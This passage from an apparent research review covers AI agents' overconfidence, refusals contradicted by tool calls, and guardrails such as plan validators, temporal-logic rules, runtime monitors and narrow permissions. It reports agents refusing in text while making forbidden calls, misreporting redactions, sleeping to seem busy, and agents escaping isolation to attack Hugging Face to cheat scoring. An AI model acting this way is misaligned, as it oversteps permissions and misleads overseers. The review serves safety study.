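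The agents' confidence rose again once they saw the finished patch. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the main risk would be finding the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures before the work than after it, although they had less information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the AUROC was 0.62 before (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). These intervals overlap so much that the data are compatible with no difference, or with a difference the other way. AUROC depends on comparing successes with failures, and the sample contains only 22 to 35 successes per model. The experiment clearly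 shows that the estimates were too high, but it doesn't establish when an agent should make them.

### What asking for bugs changed

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before estimating whether the patch was correct.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
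| Average estimate, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The instruction to look for bugs sometimes helped. One failed patch to a library catalogue added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

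For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction did little more than lower every estimate, as in the example of the ten tasks. Confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on those that didn't. Kaddour and colleagues got a far lower ECE, 0.01, by adjusting the estimates from ordinary reviews with a formula fitted to known results. A company that has a record of an agent's successes and failures could do the same without paying for longer reviews, which cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

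The other two models lost more confidence on bad patches than on good ones. Gemini's confidence fell 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, while Opus's fell 16 and 8. This would mean both models had become better at telling bad patches from good ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

A second opinion from another model wouldn't have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the agents looked for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Preference for its own work doesn't explain a model's overconfidence. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

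### Newer models

More recent models are still overconfident, some much more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder set, but the estimates dropped less than the actual success rates did.

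*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured models' confidence in answers they had already given, which is easier to judge than a task not yet begun. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material surrounded it. Strong models can therefore differ in how overconfident they are, though good calibration about answers doesn't guarantee good forecasts of long tasks.

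Agents also have to judge whether a task is still worth continuing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could estimate how much more of their budget they would need and alert the user if they were unlikely to finish. Five frontier agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that would probably fail. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget.

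### How long the work will take

Agents make the opposite mistake about time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including coding, web research and scientific work. They compared these forecasts with how long the agents took in separate runs with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
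|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

(An error of 2 times means a forecast of either twice or half the actual time.)

These agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, and an earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), found that forecasts for agent tasks were five to ten times too long. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy.

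When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5 and Sol gave times three to four times longer than for themselves, so the models can't simply be repeating how long people take. The agents' forecasts also rose roughly in proportion to the time tasks took. If one task took ten times as long as another, the forecast for it was typically about eight to thirteen times as long.

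Working for a requested time is a separate ability. When asked to work for a given period, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. But an agent that stops on time may not have worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish the task and then ran a command that made it sleep.

The agents' estimates of how long they had worked depended heavily on timestamps and similar clues in their logs. With these clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without them, they were typically off by a factor of 5.38, mostly because of errors on short questions. A language model has no internal clock, but a harness can make up for that by displaying the elapsed time. The agent would still have to estimate how much work remains.

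### Training on outcomes

A harness can also record whether each attempt succeeded, which makes it possible to train a model to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks. Training rewarded each estimate *c* according to the final outcome *Y*:

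reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single estimate. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

A model can be trained to predict its own success with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its stated chance of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. For any given chance of success, the average reward is highest when the model states that chance, so the training does not reward exaggeration. If the true chance is 30%, saying 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, while saying 80% gives 0.54.

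In the household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward variant. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. A model that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so some were hardly better by this measure.

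Discrimination improved early in the task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to write its estimate in the right format. The task success rate stayed about the same.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that this AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are harder for the model, and recognising that its present attempt is going worse than another attempt at the same task. Training improved mainly the first. Even before any feedback from the simulation, the trained agents ranked tasks by difficulty better than the untrained one. They were not detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same household task. In a second simulated environment, a text-based game, that ability did improve during the first three steps of an attempt, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. Such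 a model could help decide which tasks to hand over, but it would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt one.

The result also shows that measurements of confidence during long tasks can be misleading. Because failed attempts ran longer, a rule that gave lower scores to later steps had a higher AUROC over all steps than the untrained agent, and matched or beat every trained one. Over the first three steps, the same rule did no better than chance.

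### Information that models do not state

Training might teach a model something new about its limits, or teach it to report something it already represents. Researchers look for this existing information in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, with weights researchers fit to examples of known successes and failures.

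*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to activations from just before the model began to answer. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.84. A predictor that used only the words of the problem reached 0.64, so the activations contained information that the wording didn't easily reveal. The advantage could be smaller on coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe reached 0.91 and the wording-based predictor reached 0.86.

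Prediction became harder when a model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised success on mathematics problems from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76, which suggests that much of the information was still there in a more complicated form. Some may also have been missing, because whether a long chain of reasoning succeeds depends partly on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

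Lugoloobi and colleagues did not compare the probes with stated confidence, so their results don't show that the models fail to state what they represent. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined both in three small open-weight models answering questions. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. The direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence. Perpendicular directions can still give related predictions, so this alone doesn't prove that the model states its confidence without using the information about accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that used a probe to estimate accuracy and then adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched it. This improved calibration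 by a factor of four to seven.

Kumaran's experiments support the same conclusion in larger models. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that non-reasoning models gave to the possible answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROC for their stated confidence was only 0.51 to 0.68.

There is less evidence for agents. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, probed small coding agents as they worked. In each combination of model and task type, the better of two probing methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, higher than methods that used only the agent's output. But the probes used activations from the whole run, so they didn't predict success in advance, and the comparison didn't include the agents' own estimates. Hathidara did include them and found that, before training, an agent's uncertainty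 about each next word predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments tested. The length of the attempts explained only part of this difference.

A probe finds information that helps predict success, but the model may not be able to use that information itself. Researchers fit the probe using known outcomes, which the model doesn't have when a user asks for an estimate.

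Models' predictions about themselves may also rely less on self-knowledge than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. When the models saw the test items, their predictions correlated at 0.24 with their actual behavior. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. More capable models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behavior specifically.

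Lugoloobi and colleagues studied skill rather than behaviour, using mathematics problems for which they knew how hard students found each one and how often the model solved it. In all the models, probes predicted difficulty for students more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the estimates of the model's own difficulty predicted where GPT-OSS-20B would fail better than the estimates of student difficulty did.

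## Does a refusal or safety promise in words govern what the agent does?

A model that expects to fail at a task has a reason to decline it. Models also decline tasks they could do, because the tasks would cause harm or the user has no right to request them. In a conversation without tools, a written refusal is enough because the model can only produce text.

Suppose a hospital's assistant has a tool that opens patient records, and someone without permission asks to see one. The model can return both text for the user and a tool call for the harness, the software that runs its tools. A simple harness carries out the call without checking the text, so if the model writes "I won't open that record" but also returns the call, the record opens.

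A model can also do the opposite, giving a harmful answer without calling the tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. Mistral 7B didn't call the tool in 273 cases, but in 64.5% of those it gave a harmful answer from memory. So neither a withheld call nor a written refusal proves that the other occurred.

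### "I can't" and "I won't"

When a hospital's AI assistant says "I can't open that record", it may mean that the assistant has no suitable tool, that the hospital's rules forbid access, or that the model refused, and each of these needs a different check.

| Statement | What the user learns if it is true | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't open records" | The assistant has no tool or access | A configuration with a working tool |
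| "I'm not allowed to open that record" | A rule forbids it | The hospital's access rules |
| "I won't open that record" | The assistant will hold back | A call in the log |

If the assistant's tool can open records, "I can't open records" misleads people even when the assistant is right to refuse. Only the model's refusal kept the record closed, and it may not refuse next time. A hospital manager who reads the message may conclude that the assistant has no access to records and see no need to restrict it. A doctor who is entitled to see the record may give up instead of showing authorisation.

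The ambiguity of "I can't" also makes safety refusals harder to measure. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason the model gave. The study tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and on harmless tasks for comparison. Without tools, Gemma 4 12B cited a lack of ability in 64% of its replies to the harmless requests. Counting every "I can't" as a safety refusal would therefore overstate how often a model refuses for safety reasons.

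At most 5.2% of any model's replies to the harmful requests gave inability as the only reason for not complying, and Rodríguez and colleagues did not count these as refusals. But the two Llama 3.1 models refused without giving a reason in 65% and 71% of their replies, so it is unclear from the text whether those refusals meant "can't" or "won't".

### Refusing and acting in the same run

An agent can break an explicit promise not to act in the same turn it makes the promise. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply in which Gemma 3 wrote that it had only simulated a search for a confidential legal file and would not carry it out. The log for that turn contains a call to search the file, with privileged material included. The reply also offered to demonstrate the call, so the model may have meant it as an illustration, but a harness that ran every call it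 detected would still have searched the file.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models' text conflicts with their tool calls. They gave six commercial and open-weight models simulated tools for reaching sensitive data in fields such as medicine and finance, and used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised and, if not, to explain its refusal instead of going ahead. The models still both refused in text and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs in that condition.

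The conflict looks more serious as a share of refusals. With the safety instructions, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden tool call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, it ranged from 7.2% for Claude to 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

Not all of these were contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after the tool calls had ended. An agent might have opened the data and then declined to pass it on, which may still protect the person concerned. In a third of the runs, software outside the model also blocked forbidden calls. An agent that then wrote "I cannot access that" may have been accurately reporting the block, but its message would count as a refusal that contradicted its action. The percentages include these runs, so they may be too high. However, the word-matching rules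 missed some refusals, which would make the percentages too low.

GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of a sensitive value in its reply while passing the real value to a tool. In another run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it would follow proper security practice and not help bypass security measures. It then noted that the tools had their own access controls and tried to read four sets of passwords and keys. The controls blocked the attempt. A rough keyword-based classification suggests that Claude acknowledged the risk in its reasoning in 222 of 254 runs where it went on to make a forbidden call.

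Nawal and colleagues found that when the models they tested made a tool call on a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. The tool could only read a web page, so the call itself did little damage. But on average across the models, harmful answers followed 74.5% of such calls.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

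Developers often test refusals in chat before they give a model any tools. To see whether those results carry over to models with tools, Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in sets of three with the same aim: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one that put more pressure on a model with tools to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to detect unsafe tool calls.

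The main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

gap = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / requests refused in chat

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap | Gap under pressure | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
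| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

(The last column is for ordinary prompts with tools and follows from the study's totals.)

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of how it behaves with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but the gap between what the model refused in chat and what it did with tools was more than twice as large for Qwen. Refusals still give some information about individual requests. Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on the others, although the difference for Qwen was only ten percentage points.

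A small gap doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement either, because the model may rarely call tools at all. Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. The same problem affects Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, but in 74% it called no tool at all.

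All five models in the table are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not apply to the strongest current agents. The prompts also differed in wording, because the versions with tools explicitly referred to those tools and the chat versions didn't. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording.

### What changes when tools appear

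Rodríguez and colleagues came closer to separating them by keeping each request the same and changing its surroundings in steps. They began with ordinary chat, then described the model as an agent without giving it tools. Next they made the tools visible but asked for an answer in prose. Finally, they asked the model to use the tools. These are the refusal rates for four of the eight models:

| Model | Chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool use requested |
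|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Across all eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between the first condition and the last. Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference, but making tools visible accounted for 23–62% of the total fall. Part of the fall may come from a change in scoring, because a language model judged the replies in chat, while the researchers checked for calls to the relevant tool in the conditions with tools.

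A direction in the model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in chat also separated them when the model had tools, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. The models therefore still represented the harm, which counts against the explanation that they fail to recognise it when it takes the form of an action.

What changed was the relation between that representation and refusing. Let *h* be the strength of the harm signal. The researchers estimated the threshold *h*\* at which a model refuses half the time:

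P(refuse | *h*\*) = 1/2

In all eight models, *h*\* was higher with tools than in chat. In chat, a model would usually refuse a request that registered as mildly harmful, but with tools it might make a tool call instead. The gap was smaller for the requests that registered as most harmful.

This comparison assumes that a given value of *h* means the same thing in both settings. That is uncertain, because the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests in chat differed considerably from the best one with tools. The results also don't show which stage of training produced the higher threshold.

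### Why restoring the signal repaired so little

Gupta and colleagues tried to repair the failure from inside the model. They calculated a direction *r* from chat prompts by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones:

*r* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal signal is how far a prompt's activations *x* extend along this direction, *r* · *x*. With tools, the signal weakened in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

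If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers reset the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt and ran the model again.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Because the model made no call | Because it made a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
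| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |

(Some rows don't add up because of rounding.)

Only Gemma improved in most cases, and it had made only about 40 unsafe calls to begin with. When the models still called a tool, 80–96% of the calls were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more than which action it chooses. Strengthening the signal further didn't solve this, because in Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of the calls on harmless requests.

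Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or on parts of the model that they didn't adjust. Alternatively, *r* may not be a refusal signal. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but removing it in chat made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often.

Rodríguez and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found that tools shifted the activations along a similar direction, but no more than along random directions. The weakening that Gupta and colleagues observed may therefore be partly a side effect of a very different prompt. If so, resetting one number would leave most of the change in place, including the higher threshold for refusing.

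### Training on written refusals

If refusing in text and withholding a tool call were unrelated, training a model on one shouldn't affect the other. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests answered normally. None of the examples contained a tool call, and the harmful requests differed from those in the test.

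In three models, the training carried over to tool calls. Mistral Nemo's calls on harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. All three still used the tool for about 95% or more of harmless requests. However, Mistral Nemo still called the tool on more than a quarter of harmful requests, down from 90%.

In the other four models, the training damaged ordinary tool use. Llama 3.2 3B made the call for only 80.7% of harmless requests, Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped making it, and Qwen2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model once and used the same settings for all of them, so different settings might have worked better for these four.

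Strengthening an activation direction associated with written refusals reduced Mistral Nemo's tool calls on harmful requests by 71 percentage points more than a random adjustment did. In Qwen2.5, the same kind of change increased such calls by 12 points. Written refusal and tool use are therefore connected in some models, but a developer can't assume that training one will control the other.

Adding safety instructions to the system prompt is a simpler remedy. In Gupta and colleagues' test, such instructions reduced the gap between chat and tools in all five models compared with a neutral prompt. The gap fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

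### Recognising a wrong and joining in

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows that an agent's own objections may do little to restrain it. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills on tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

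Like the agent that acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, other agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, METR reports. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90% soon took part.

Unlike agents that agree to a procedure and then ignore it, these agents broke no promise, because they had not told a user that they would refuse. Their objections appeared in their private reasoning, and someone who read only that reasoning might have expected them to stop.

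The participation rate is weak evidence about released products, because OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent.

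## How can plans and safety assurances be tied to checks of what is feasible?

An AI system needs the means to act to keep a promise to do something, but its promise not to do something is most reliable when it has no way to do it. For example, a hospital assistant that has no way to send reminders is bound to break a promise to send one at nine, while one that has no way to open a patient's record will keep a promise not to open it.

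Some safety promises are about not doing something, but keeping them requires action. A delivery robot that tells people "I will stop if a person comes near" is promising not to hit anyone, but once it is moving, it can avoid a collision only by braking in time.

### Can the robot stop in time?

To keep its promise, the robot has to detect the person, decide to stop, and brake within the distance that remains. If it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to detect the person and react, and then slows at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance is

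*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose a robot says it will stop before reaching a person. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It needs 1.5 metres to stop, covering 0.75 metres while reacting and another 0.75 while braking. If its sensor detects people only within 1.2 metres, it will still be moving at almost 1 metre per second when it reaches the person. Even if the robot sends the stop command every time and its brakes work as designed, it can't keep its promise at that speed because the sensor's range is too short.

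| Robot | Stopping distance | Within the sensor's 1.2 metres? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.5 m | No |
| Speed limited to 1 m/s | 0.83 m | Yes |
| Heavy load halves the braking rate | 2.25 m | No |
| A language model takes two more seconds to decide | 4.5 m | No |

Limiting the robot's speed makes its promise to act feasible without a better sensor, and the motor controller can enforce the limit by ignoring commands to go faster. The last row is a good reason to leave emergency braking to software that is simpler and faster than a language model.

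### Returning errors to the planner

Other promises fail for reasons a program can detect before the robot moves. In the plan to put away the milk, the robot tries to open the fridge while its only gripper is full. A *plan validator*, which checks each step's preconditions in order, catches this mistake.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method built around such checks. The language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics, including a validator, tests it. If the plan fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. In the milk example, the error might be "Step 4: the gripper must be empty", and the model could revise the plan so that the robot opens the fridge before it fetches the milk. The loop ends when every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

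A validator is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid plan. If the loop returns only plans that a sound validator has accepted, the system is sound too, however poor the model's suggestions are. The system may still miss a plan that exists, because it can accept only what the model proposes, so it isn't *complete*. Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from VAL, a standard validator, raised success to 82% on block-stacking tasks and 70% on delivery tasks. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

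The model can't simply act as its own validator. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles similar to map colouring when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second copy of the model, with no tools of its own, review each proposed action using the same history. Agents still broke a precondition in 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and they ran out of allowed steps in 15% of attempts instead of 0.6%.

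Some language models can now match the best conventional planning programs. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Better models propose valid plans more often, but they don't guarantee that every plan they propose is valid. Corrêa and colleagues still checked every plan with the plan validator VAL and discarded those that failed.

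A validator can also intervene before the model has finished reasoning. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, paused three open-weight models at points where they wrote words such as "wait", and had them write out the plan they had so far. If the validator, VAL, found a broken precondition, the model received the error and continued reasoning. If the plan was valid, the system stopped the model and used that plan. Stopping there matters because models sometimes discard valid plans. On one set of elevator tasks, 84% of the largest model's failures came after it had produced a valid plan.

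| Model size | No feedback | Feedback after each full plan | Feedback during and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 55% | 83% | 91% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 93% | 98% |

(The percentages are tasks solved, averaged over five kinds of task.)

The smallest model gained little because it seldom produced a valid plan. A conventional planner solved all of these tasks, so engineers who have a complete formal description of a task may not need a language model to search for the plan. The loop is more useful when they can check plans but have no ready-made planner. In the VirtualHome household simulator, it raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 61%.

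On a real robot, the validator also needs the current facts. In *Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a robot gets many of these facts from its sensors and updates them after each action. Before it grasps an object, the robot must be next to the object, see it and be able to reach it with its arm, and software must find a workable grip. The robot completed more than 80% of its tasks. However, after a command to move, the system assumes that the robot has arrived. If the robot stops half a metre short, only the check of the arm's reach might reveal the mistake.

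Developers also have to decide what happens when no plan passes. In the tests in *Prefix Executability* (2026), tool-using agents had up to five chances to get a plan past the paper's verifier, and if all five failed, the agent acted without an approved plan. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures agents, but in a hospital it would mean that failing the check doesn't stop an agent from acting.

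### Rules for the whole route

Many safety rules concern what must never happen on the way to a goal. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses such rules with operators that include G, "always", and F, "eventually". A hospital could write

G ¬enter(ward 3) ∧ F at(pharmacy)

for "never enter ward 3, and at some point reach the pharmacy". A route through ward 3 may be executable and reach the pharmacy, but it breaks the rule.

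Someone has to write the right formulas for each building and update them as things move. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that gives much of this work to a language model. A designer writes general rules in plain English, such as not to harm anyone, and the model uses these rules and the robot's current map to write the formulas. The model doesn't receive the user's messages, so they can't make it drop a rule. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the formulas. If the plan violates any of them, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

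Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the robot's planner proposes. They tested it against a program that rewrites harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, until a planner accepts them. In simulation, the attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacking program had access to RoboGuard's internal state, its success rate rose to 5.2%. On a real robot, every such attack succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

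The theorem doesn't cover whether the formulas are right, and the remaining failures came from wrong formulas. In some tests, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When it wrote formulas without reasoning first, successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The formulas also depend on the map. In one test, the robot had orders to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. RoboGuard wrote a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had found them.

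Formulas can also expose impossible instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that control physical equipment, describes a test in which the Lang2LTL system translated 52 navigation commands for a four-legged robot into formulas. No route could satisfy 12 of the commands, and the planner stopped on those instead of attempting them.

Later systems differ in what they check and when they add rules. *EvoPlan* (2026) checks both the robot's plan and its recorded movements using signal temporal logic, which can set limits on measured quantities such as distance. *LogicGuard* (2025) has a language model write new rules after a task fails. In one set of tests, its developers allowed at most two rounds of new rules to avoid restricting the robot too much.

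### A simple controller that takes over

A route that avoids ward 3 can still end in a collision if someone steps into the corridor. *Runtime assurance* therefore keeps checking while the robot moves. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, as combining a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

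In the delivery robot, the untrusted controller might be a language model that picks destinations and speeds. The monitor repeatedly calculates the stopping distance and compares it with the distance to the nearest person. When the margin between them becomes too small, the safe controller takes over and brakes. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the safe controller. According to *GURU* (2026), aerospace engineers have applied this pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

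The guarantee holds only if the monitor has accurate information and switches while the safe controller can still recover. Engineers work out in advance a set of states, the *region of attraction*, from which the safe controller can bring the system back under control. If they can verify only a small region, the monitor has to intervene early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to give a mobile robot more freedom by calculating the region for its current situation and switching among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the untrusted controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples.

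A robot on a flat floor is usually safe once it stops, so stopping is an easy fallback. A drone can't just cut its motors, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The safe controllers for these machines have a more difficult task and are harder to verify.

Runtime assurance is attractive partly because a company could replace the language model without repeating the whole safety argument. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), nobody had precisely stated the conditions that justify doing so, and a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. This might happen when engineers test a monitor only on one model's plans, because they then don't know whether it will catch the different mistakes of the next model.

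### Taking the action away

An action that the agent cannot take needs none of these checks. For example, a hospital can limit its assistant's account to the records of patients treated by the doctor using it. Keeping the promise "I won't open other patients' records" then no longer depends on the model's judgement, how persuasive a user is, or whether the reply matches the tool call.

Permissions can also be narrow and temporary. Li and colleagues describe a system for trapped-ion experiments in which a tool call reaches the equipment only if it carries an authorisation token for that exact call. The system issues the token after the script has run in a simulator without exceeding any device's limits, or after a human operator has approved it. If the agent then changes the call, the token no longer matches it.

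This kind of limit works only if the agent has no other route to the same result. An agent without a tool for deleting files can still delete them if it has a general command line. An assistant without access to a colleague's calendar may find the password in a shared file. The supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages. Testers should try to perform the forbidden action using everything the agent can access, not just read its list of tools.

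Removing a system's abilities can't support a promise that it will act. For example, a robot without motors can't run into anyone, but it also can't deliver medicine.

### Deciding when to ask for help

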